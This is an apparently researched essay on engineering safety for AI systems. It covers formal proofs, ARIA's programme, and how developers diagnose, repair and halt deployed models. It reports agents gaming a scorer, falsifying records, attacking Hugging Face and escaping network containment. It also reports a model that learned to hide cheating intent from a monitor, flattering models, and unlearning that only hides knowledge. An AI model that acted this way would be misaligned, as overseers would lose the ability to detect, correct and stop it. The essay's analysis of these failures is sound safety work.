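In another test, leading models wrote specifications for real software that were almost always grammatically correct but matched the code only about 46% of the time. When researchers asked Claude to describe one program, it essentially gave the textbook version of the underlying method. A proof about that description would have been valid, but it would have been about different software. For this reason, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) judges a formal proof partly by how well the verified model matches the system as built. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technology but doesn't trust a system merely because someone has "formally verified" it.

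### Proofs about the network itself

These are all proofs about ordinary programs. Proofs about neural networks are much harder, though Rice's theorem doesn't rule them out.

For networks that control machines, one promising method resembles an argument about a ball in a bowl. If friction steadily drains the ball's energy, and the ball starts with too little to reach the rim, it will never escape, whichever way it rolls. Engineers look for a similar quantity $V$ for a power grid. They have to show that from any safe state $x$, the controller's next action leads to a state $x'$ with

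$$V(x')\le V(x)$$

If all dangerous states have a higher $V$ than the starting state, the grid can never reach one, so nobody has to trace every possible future. People may be unable to find a suitable $V$ by hand, but a second network can learn one and a simpler program can check it. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers this a promising alternative where a direct proof about a network running a power grid may be infeasible.

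It is much less clear how this would work for a language model with a trillion parameters. Engineers can define a power grid's safe states in terms of voltages and loads, but nobody knows how to define the safe states of a conversation.

Developers can leave the neural network out of the proof, as the gate does, or out of the finished product. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful provable systems will generally not be neural networks. Instead, networks would learn useful methods, and AI would then rewrite those methods as ordinary code with a proof attached. The finished product would lose any ability that can't be rewritten this way. They observe that chatbots and translation systems outperform anything people know how to program, and customers are paying for those abilities. The leading companies still release their general-purpose models based on tests and monitoring, without a proof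 of this kind.

### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is the Safeguarded AI programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and was meant to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple also hoped to build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", which would do for AI in general what the gate does for the grid.

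Both parts of the plan have changed. ARIA (2025) explained in an interview that it had cancelled the phase that would have trained specialised AI models because Dalrymple thought he would probably select none of the applicants. He expected ordinary frontier models to have many of the necessary skills soon. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools. It later cancelled a planned round of funding for applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. By May 2026, Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely.

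ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists a budget of £59 million for the programme, which is due to end in late 2027. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million, and their aims include containing AI agents and protecting the code on millions of Android devices. ARIA is still building and testing the main product, a free toolkit that large numbers of AI agents will be able to use to model systems and prove things about them.

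Some of the groundwork for showing that a system is safe exists. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists several completed projects on the underlying theory, which is meant to provide a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes and chance. One applied team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with companies to test AI tools. Balancing a power grid is still listed as a possible use.

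AI learned to write proofs sooner than ARIA had expected, which supports the reply about cost. The programme's history also shows that cheaper proofs are not enough to get companies to put their most capable models behind a gate.

### Services instead of one agent

Designers can also reduce what they have to prove by building less general systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI need not be a single agent with long-term goals. It could consist of many services, each with a limited task, limited resources and a stopping point. One service might design a bridge, another check the design, and a third estimate the cost. People could inspect the results between steps, as they can with Bostrom's genie.

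Dalrymple and colleagues describe a service of this kind for writing proofs. It would learn only from mathematics and computer science, and it could act only by sending a proof to a checker. A system with so little knowledge of the outside world and contact with it would have few opportunities to seek power there.

This approach gives up the convenience of a system that can take a vague request and work out the rest. People have to divide up the task and pass results from one service to the next. If they hand that work to another AI system, the services may start to behave like one agent, and checking each one separately won't reveal what they do together.

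Specialised systems exist, including some for writing proofs, but frontier developers have mostly built general-purpose ones. Anthropic used its general-purpose model for the 123 libraries. Companies do sell general models as narrow products, but the models remain general even when their task is narrow. OpenAI's agents were working on a bounded task, a coding test, when they attacked Hugging Face. Drexler's design would limit what the agents could do and reach, as well as their task.

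### Raising autonomy in steps

Another approach is to keep the general system but expand its authority only as fast as people show that they can control it. Suppose that an AI system prepares a company's payments and a clerk approves each one. After 3,000 payments without a serious error, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. At 10,000 payments a day, that rate could still mean about 10 serious errors a day. If the company lets the system make payments of up to £100 without approval, those errors would cost about £1,000 a day at most. With a limit of £10,000 per payment, they could cost £100,000 a day, so the company should collect much more evidence before raising the limit that far.

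The company has to test the clerk too, for instance by mixing 50 faulty payments in with the real ones and counting how many the clerk misses. It should also practise stopping the system and reversing what it has done. A wide competence gap makes such tests harder to design, because the company has to invent faults as subtle as the system's own.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a version with proofs, in which the system may run for a fixed period and then shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A shorter period also makes the proof easier, since it has to cover less of the future.

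This design mainly gives up speed. Even a careful company can't rule out that a system will behave differently once it has more authority. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can ask for permission before they act, and users can turn many of these requests off. But users may do that because they find the requests tedious, without having shown that they would still catch a mistake.

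### An AI that explains but does not act

Bengio proposes to leave out the agent altogether. His "Scientist AI" would try to explain observations and answer questions, with no goals of its own in the world. It would consider many possible theories and weigh each by how well it fits the evidence. If $T$ stands for a theory and $E$ for the evidence so far, the probability that an action $A$ will cause harm is

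$$P(\text{harm}\mid A,E)=\sum_T P(T\mid E)\,P(\text{harm}\mid A,T)$$

Suppose someone asks whether it is safe to release water from a dam. One theory of the river has a 95% chance of being right and implies a 0.1% risk of a flood. A rival theory has a 5% chance of being right and implies a 40% risk. The combined risk is about 2.1%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 0.1% and might approve the release.

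Scientist AI could also act as the gate for an agent and block any action whose estimated risk was too high. It would learn its world model, so nobody would have to write one. But nobody can calculate the sum exactly for a realistic range of theories. Neural networks can approximate it, and in principle the approximation improves with more computing power, but at any given time it may leave out the one theory that predicts disaster.

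A system that only answers questions can't book a flight or repair a program by itself. People could regain some of that ability by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer, but doing so would create an agent. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop this design. The leading companies are competing to sell agents, so they would probably be more likely to adopt a version that protects other systems than one that replaces them.

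### Shaping what a model learns

Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* proposes "intentional design", which keeps the neural network and its abilities but changes how developers train it. The essay compares current training to fertilising a tree and letting it grow wild, and intentional design to something like bonsai. Developers would watch which concepts and mechanisms form inside a model during training, encourage the ones they want and remove the others.

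A simple way to do this is to add a detector to the training goal. Suppose that a probe gives a score, $s$, for how strongly the model seems to be planning to cheat. Developers could then train the model to minimise

$$L_{\text{task}}+\lambda s$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary error and $\lambda$ sets how much the score matters. The model can lower $s$ by cheating less. It can also lower $s$ by representing its plans in a way that the probe doesn't pick up, and gradient descent makes no distinction between the two. Suppose that a probe catches 90 of every 100 attempts to cheat before training and none afterwards. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat only in ways the probe misses.

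Something similar happened with written reasoning in 2025, when OpenAI researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found an intention to cheat in its chain of thought. The model learned to leave the intention out and often kept cheating. Goodfire's essay does not discuss this danger, and it proposes intentional design without reporting results from a model trained that way.

Developers can lower the risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only to check the result. If those detectors also stop finding the problem, it is more likely to be gone. But if developers keep retraining until the held-out detectors find nothing, they are in effect training against those too.

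Using interpretability to find and correct the cause of a problem is safer than rewarding a model for changing what interpretability tools show. Anthropic researchers used descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity to trace a problem to badly translated training data, which they could then fix. This approach preserves almost all of the model's abilities, which helps explain why a frontier company was willing to use it, but it works only for faults that researchers can trace to a cause.

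## Can a deployed model be diagnosed, repaired and stopped?

Programmers routinely trace faults in ordinary software to their causes. If an online shop charges tax twice, a programmer can repeat the faulty order, follow the calculation to the line that adds the tax a second time, and delete that line. The programmer then runs the shop's tests to see whether the change broke anything, and adds a new test to catch the fault if it returns. If the repair goes wrong, the shop can go back to the previous version.

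No single line of code makes a language model flatter people, so developers have to correct such habits less directly. They have four main ways to do it:

| Correction | What changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions | The text that the model reads before each conversation | The weights stay the same, so the habit may come back |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training on chosen examples | Other behaviour may change too |
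| Retraining | The whole network, or a late stage of its training | It is slow and expensive, and the new model may have new faults |
| Rollback | The whole model, which an earlier version replaces | Users lose the other improvements, and the earlier version may have the same fault |

Developers can also leave the model alone and change the ordinary software around it, for instance by adding a filter that blocks certain answers.

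### How OpenAI withdrew a flattering model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model available in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The company gave a fuller account in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The trouble arose in reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers, several signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal may measure whether an answer is correct and another whether users like it. In simplified form, the total score is

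$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the score from signal $i$ and $w_i$ is the weight that developers give it.

The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. Suppose the main signal favours a candid answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and each of two changes shifts the balance by 2 points towards flattery. The candid answer still wins by 1 point with either change alone, but the flattering answer wins by 1 point when both are made.

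OpenAI tested the combined model, and the results looked good both on its standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. But people often like agreeable answers, so the trial had much the same bias as the new training signal and was a poor check on it. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, even though OpenAI wrote in its specification that its models should not flatter, as the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025).

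Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway because the measurements were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and late that night it changed the model's instructions. This reduced the harm quickly because it required no training. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The full reversal came about five days after the release began.

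Simon Willison (2025), a software developer, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in the model's personality. The comparison is fair, but engineers investigating an outage can often reproduce the failure and confirm its cause. OpenAI could say only that each of several changes may have contributed. To find out which mattered, it would have to train versions with and without each change. Five changes have 32 possible combinations, and each would need its own training run and tests.

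Rollback let OpenAI remove the fault without knowing its cause, which is very useful in an emergency. It worked because a recent version with more balanced answers was available. The company still had to find the cause before it could safely bring back the improvements, and it could not take back the advice people had already received.

### Looking for the cause of the Hugging Face attack

A far more serious failure followed in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on cybersecurity tasks. About 1,200 agents that the company had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that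 evaluates AI systems.

OpenAI did not realise that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to examine how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at the company over three visits and obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at a million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would have needed about 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 working years.

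So the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. The analysis used roughly $400,000 of computing at list prices. The AI analysts overlooked a large amount of data for one early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One agent in the attack had passed off a malicious action as harmless, and the AI analyst's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, it suggested the first may have been too harsh, because other agents had approved the action.

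The investigators did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them and were not confident they would have noticed. They also thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of its mistakes, but no such person could have done the work in the time available.

The agents had also falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases the investigators found were obvious, small-scale experiments. Still, investigators of AI systems have to consider whether the system altered its own records, a problem plane crash investigators don't usually have with flight recorders.

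Despite these problems, the investigators found a convincing explanation for how the attack began. An estimated 30–40% of the programs in the test were impossible to break into by the required method. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to trick the automatic scorer, and the attack seems to have grown out of their attempts to learn how the scorer worked. The agents believed it would check how they had obtained each answer, but METR understands that OpenAI had not switched on this check.

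Removing the impossible tasks would be an easy repair but may not be enough, because they don't explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that they recognised as outside their assignment. One OpenAI researcher noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests, but METR's investigation did not cover that question.

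According to The Decoder, METR has said that finding the root cause of an incident would require investigators to run the models again in similar situations, search the training data for earlier cases of the same behaviour, and interview staff. Ideally, they would also train versions without parts of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. This could take weeks or months for a single incident, and by May 2026 METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

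The July investigators could not do the most direct of these experiments. A research model that OpenAI had not intended to release accounted for about 95% of the agents, and the company had deactivated it, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it. That was a sensible way to prevent another attack, but it also prevented anyone from testing an explanation on the model itself. Engineers who ground an aircraft can still run its engine on a test stand, and a company could similarly keep a dangerous model in a secure place where a few investigators can run it. (Who should have that access is a question for companies and governments.)

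### Side effects of fine-tuning

Even when developers know which behaviour they want to change, fine-tuning may also change others. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of supplying insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and some of these answers recommended that AI enslave people. The effect did not appear when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so it seems to have come from what the examples implied about the model's intentions as well as from the code.

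Developers trying to correct a fault would not normally train on examples like these, so the experiment does not show how often well-meant corrections go wrong. The GPT-4o update is better evidence of this, because ordinary improvements changed how the model treated people on many topics.

Shone and Dunlap studied models' internal activity and found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which may be one reason for such side effects. If developers strengthen a neuron to correct one behaviour, they may also change every other behaviour that depends on it.

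Fine-tuning can change a model's internal activity even on text unrelated to the training. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers gave random text to a model before and after narrow fine-tuning and measured the difference in its activity on the first few tokens. When they added this difference to the model's activity as it wrote, the output was similar to the fine-tuning data. This could help an investigator who has both versions of a model but doesn't know what it was fine-tuned to do. However, the method reveals the subject of the training more readily than its effects on behaviour.

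So developers need to test much more than the behaviour they set out to correct. Suppose they check 200 other behaviours with 100 trials each and find no failures. By the rule of three, any one of those behaviours could still fail up to 3% of the time, and developers would learn little from the 20,000 trials about behaviours they had not thought to test.

Developers can turn a new failure into a test, as programmers do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company had trained to work on long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and worked on the model's alignment. The new tests can show whether those failures have stopped, but a model may pass them and still have the tendency that caused the failures.

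### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget something specific, such as how to attack computer systems. Developers usually check the result by testing the model on that subject. If it used to answer most questions correctly and now does no better than guessing, the dangerous knowledge seems to be gone.

Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models that other researchers had put through unlearning, and concluded that most of the methods appear to hide knowledge instead of removing it. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the detailed results in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026). The test had 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave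 to the full text of the four answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still received the highest probability on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

The researchers found two main ways the knowledge was hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity disrupted the internal calculation, much like a backdoor trigger. The methods that looked most successful in the ordinary exam worked this way. In other models, the right answer seemed to form partway through the network before later layers suppressed it.

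They confirmed this by changing the networks directly. In several models, returning a few dozen of the roughly 460,000 neurons to their earlier state made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. For two of the unlearning methods, removing a single pattern from the model's activity raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Such small changes could not have brought back so much of the knowledge if the training had erased it.

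Other researchers had reached similar conclusions without looking inside the models. In a 2024 experiment by Deeb and Roger, fine-tuning a model on some of the facts it had supposedly forgotten also restored others, and accuracy returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft study in which standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten information, but its answers to different questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise.

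Hiding knowledge still helps against casual users, especially if the model stays on a company's servers, where outsiders can't retrain it. It protects much less once the company publishes the weights. The nine models that did better in the second exam may have lost more of the knowledge, or hidden it in a way this exam doesn't detect.

Programmers can delete a feature from ordinary software because they know which code provides it. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), trained models are not organised in a way that allows this. Developers can instead filter dangerous material out of the training data, or build the model so that they can later switch off a certain kind of knowledge. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes research on the second option, which aims to block most people's access to such knowledge while trusted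 users keep theirs. Both options require developers to recognise the danger before they train the model.

### How quickly can a company stop a model?

How long a faulty system keeps running depends on three delays:

$$T=t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{halt}}$$

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that new monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they have to pause the run. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

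The new system faced a real incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run reached the internet, despite OpenAI's efforts to prevent this, and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

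OpenAI later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any work in which they used tools. It announced the pause on 25 September, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company as explaining that its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption proved false. The monitoring worked, but detecting a breach quickly does little good unless the run is then stopped.

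OpenAI's *Control Room* has since described a central system for halting models. According to the paper, the system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops the output if the system itself breaks down.

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents performed about 17,600 actions in two and a half days, or roughly 290 an hour. At that rate, a delay of 35 seconds would allow about three actions, and a delay of two and a half hours would allow more than 700.

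A 35-second halt would have ended the September incident within about 20 minutes, if the person who acknowledged the alert had stopped the run at once. It would have made little difference in July, when OpenAI took at least a week to recognise what its models had done. The halt is only the last of the three delays, and in both July 2026 and April 2025 the company lost most of the time in the first two.

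The easiest time to stop a model is before its release. On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI lost time and money, but no customer had to give up a service they were already using.

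### What stopping costs, and what it leaves unrepaired

ChatGPT and the company's paid service for developers kept running during the September pause, according to 北京商报. The pause is therefore little evidence of how much would be lost if a model that people rely on were switched off.

Suppose that a hospital uses a model to sort incoming messages by urgency, and a monitor raises an alarm. If the fault is real, leaving the model on will do harm $H$. Switching it off will do harm $C$, because staff will get to some urgent messages late. If $p$ is the probability that the fault is real, the hospital should switch the model off when

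$$p>\frac{C}{H}$$

If $C$ is 10 and $H$ is 100, the hospital should act on any alarm that has more than a 10% chance of being real. If it then closes the office that sorted messages by hand, $C$ rises to 60, and it should leave the model on unless the chance is above 60%. The model hasn't changed, but the hospital is less safe because it now has good reason to ignore warnings it would once have acted on.

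OpenAI's rule that staff must pause a run unless they can show that the alarm is false suits research, where a pause mostly delays work and costs money. A similar rule would be practical for a hospital only if the hospital kept $C$ low, for example by keeping an older model ready and having staff practise working without either model. OpenAI had a good replacement for GPT-4o and still needed about a day to move all users to it.

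Stopping a model also leaves its weights unchanged, so the fault will still be there when someone restarts it. OpenAI resumed work with better security after the July attack, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the improvements proved insufficient. After the September incident, the company closed the gap in its network restrictions at two separate layers. Engineers can test this kind of repair in the usual way, but it doesn't change how the model tends to respond to restrictions. According to 北京商报, the model tried to get around the network restrictions even though its training had already penalised such attempts.

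OpenAI abandoned that model's training run instead of trying to repair the model, and planned a new run with further measures to improve alignment. It had also restored an older version of GPT-4o, locked away the main model in the Hugging Face attack and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In each case, the company withdrew or replaced the model without publicly establishing which part of its training was at fault. If a replacement is trained in the same way, it may have the same fault.

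OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The guidelines include a section on investigating incidents. OpenAI says it is still working towards full safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

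## Who understands the system when AI does the building?

Until recently, people designed the process that produces a neural network's weights, though not the weights themselves. They wrote the training code, prepared the data and ran the experiments, so when a model went wrong they had some idea of what they had done to it. AI systems now do much of this work, and people could stop understanding the process unless AI can also explain what it builds.

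### How much of the work AI does

The leading companies measure AI's share of their work in different ways. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to fix a broken data pipeline, a job that would take a person three hours. The agent writes all the code, but the engineer has to correct its approach once along the way. The same job counts differently on each measure:

| Measure | Figure for 2026 | How the pipeline job counts |
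|---|---|---|
| Code contributions at Anthropic that Claude wrote | Over 90% in September | As Claude's work |
| Anthropic's research and development that Claude led | 26% in August | Probably as led by Claude |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed unaided | 46% in October | Not as a success |
| Code changes at Google DeepMind that needed a person to steer or contribute | About 88% | As needing a person |

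Anthropic gave the code figure in an October securities filing, and Google DeepMind's figure comes from a report by the news site Decrypt the same month. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains the other two. Claude "leads" a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Anthropic weights each task by the time people spend on such work. Claude's share was under 1% in February. OpenAI's figure has risen from 23% in March, but its researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so some of the rise may come from better choices.

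Averages like these hide large differences between tasks. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs finished models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). More code also does not mean proportionally more research. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher achieves, assuming that the code is as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree.

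People still decide most of what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. But that may be changing too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research. It matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

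### Less time to understand each model

In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. Using benchmark scores, it found that progress on well-specified tasks over the previous year was 1.9 times as fast as the trend from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

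Outsiders can't check that attribution. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The acceleration itself is also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that it shows clearly only when the data include unreleased models. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors, which then do the same.) The case that progress has sped up is fairly strong, but the conclusion that it has doubled depends on several choices that reasonable people could make differently.

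Faster progress can shorten the useful life of an explanation by a larger proportion than it shortens the life of the model. Suppose researchers need four months to investigate a model thoroughly. Their findings are useful for eight months if the company replaces the model after twelve, but for only two if it replaces the model after six. Companies could also make bigger improvements instead of more frequent releases, and some findings will carry over to the next model. But researchers have to check which ones do, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only about two months after GPT-6 Astra.

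The people involved are also working at an unusual pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates what a doubling would require of them. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. If each has contributed half of the progress and computing power keeps growing as before, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the total, since 1 + 3 is twice 1 + 1. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that treats the two as equally important,

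$$\text{rate of discovery}\propto\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{computing power}}$$

so tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times at the start of the acceleration, and guesses that the figure is now around ten because researchers make the easiest discoveries first.

Cotra stresses that this is a rough estimate, but it shows how understanding could fall behind. A researcher who does ten days' work in one still has only one day to think about it, so each result gets about a tenth as much attention as before.

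A company could deal with this by slowing down. In November, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that each company set limits based on its models' pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross a limit only when its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Pretraining loss is a model's error in predicting text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of Anthropic and published the company's own loss curve, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, such as not reflecting what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The milestone may be even harder to define, because researchers can measure loss precisely but have no agreed measure of understanding.

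### What people lose when they stop building

Programmers learn how a system works partly by debugging it. Several OpenAI teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI presents this as a sign that agents are good at troubleshooting, which it probably is. The researchers may also be learning less about the systems they depend on, but the company did not measure that.

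METR (2026) ran into a related difficulty when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. This shows dependence on AI, or at least a strong preference for it, but these developers may still be able to program without it.

Shen and Tamkin tested learning directly in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a code library that was new to them. On a quiz afterwards, programmers who had an AI assistant averaged 50%, while those who worked without one averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things did better than people who handed over the work. The experiment was small and covered a single session, so it can't show what happens to experts over years.

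Aviation has more experience with experts who rarely do the work by hand. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation switched off. Their ability to control the plane was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots need these skills when the automation breaks down, and they correspond to the first two steps of maintenance, which are noticing a fault and finding its cause. These pilots had also learned to fly by hand before relying on automation, whereas an engineer who joins an AI company today may never have built a training system without AI.

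Someone also has to review what the agents produce. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours (5.7 eight-hour workdays) per researcher per day. Spending six minutes reviewing each hour would take a researcher 4.6 hours, more than half the working day. Much of that running time may need no review, but missed errors can spread. On 7 October, the day after releasing a large set of AI-generated mathematical results, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised fourteen others the same day.

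### AI can also do the explaining

Interpretability researchers can use agents too. If AI speeds up explanation as much as it speeds up construction, people need not fall further behind. Goodfire's research on single neurons is the clearest example so far, because nobody could describe hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. The researchers trace which earlier neurons make a given neuron active and which later ones use its output. They then sort these cases into a few groups, called modes, each corresponding to one job the neuron does. After an agent describes the neuron, a second model predicts the neuron's behaviour from the description alone, and the researchers run the network to check the prediction.

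That comparison makes the descriptions checkable. The network's activity shows whether a prediction was right, so an agent gains nothing by writing a description that merely sounds convincing. Suppose the second model has to pick which of two passages activates the neuron, for 20 pairs. If the description were useless and the model had to guess, it would get at least 19 right only about once in 50,000 attempts. A person can make this comparison without knowing how either AI system works.

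The test can only catch errors that its passages expose. Tigges and colleagues discuss a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado but also, in rare cases, to tornadoes. An agent might describe it as a Colorado neuron, and that description would do very well until someone tested it on a passage about a tornado. The descriptions are also most precise for roughly the top and bottom 3% of a neuron's activity, so one that works in those ranges may be wrong outside them.

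### Who explains the explainer?

If nobody understands the AI system that writes an explanation, it is unclear why anyone should trust the explanation. People could ask another system to examine the first, but then they would have to trust that one, and so on, which philosophers call a regress.

Companies already depend on such explanations, even to measure how much they depend on AI. Anthropic's estimate of how much work Claude leads is based partly on Claude's own ratings, and OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded. Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics in his analysis but no other person did. These figures may all be correct, but if Claude rates its own contribution too generously, for instance, asking Claude to check the ratings may not reveal the error.

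Explanations matter more when they concern misconduct. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack had to leave most of the reading to AI analysts, and that Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI called such tools "super, super unreliable". The Decoder quotes Anthropic describing a scenario in which AI systems build their successors and rare flaws in their values compound, "growing more frequent but less understood".

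One proposed solution is to use a weaker model that people have more reason to trust. Such a model may be too limited to plan an elaborate deception, and researchers may have had years to study it. But it may also be too weak to notice deception. METR's *February 2026 progress report* describes an experiment in which one model had to detect whether another was secretly pursuing an extra task, and the relative strength of the two affected how often it succeeded. A weak model is most useful for easy checks. It might never write a good description of a neuron, but it can compare 20 predictions with 20 results, and so can an ordinary program.

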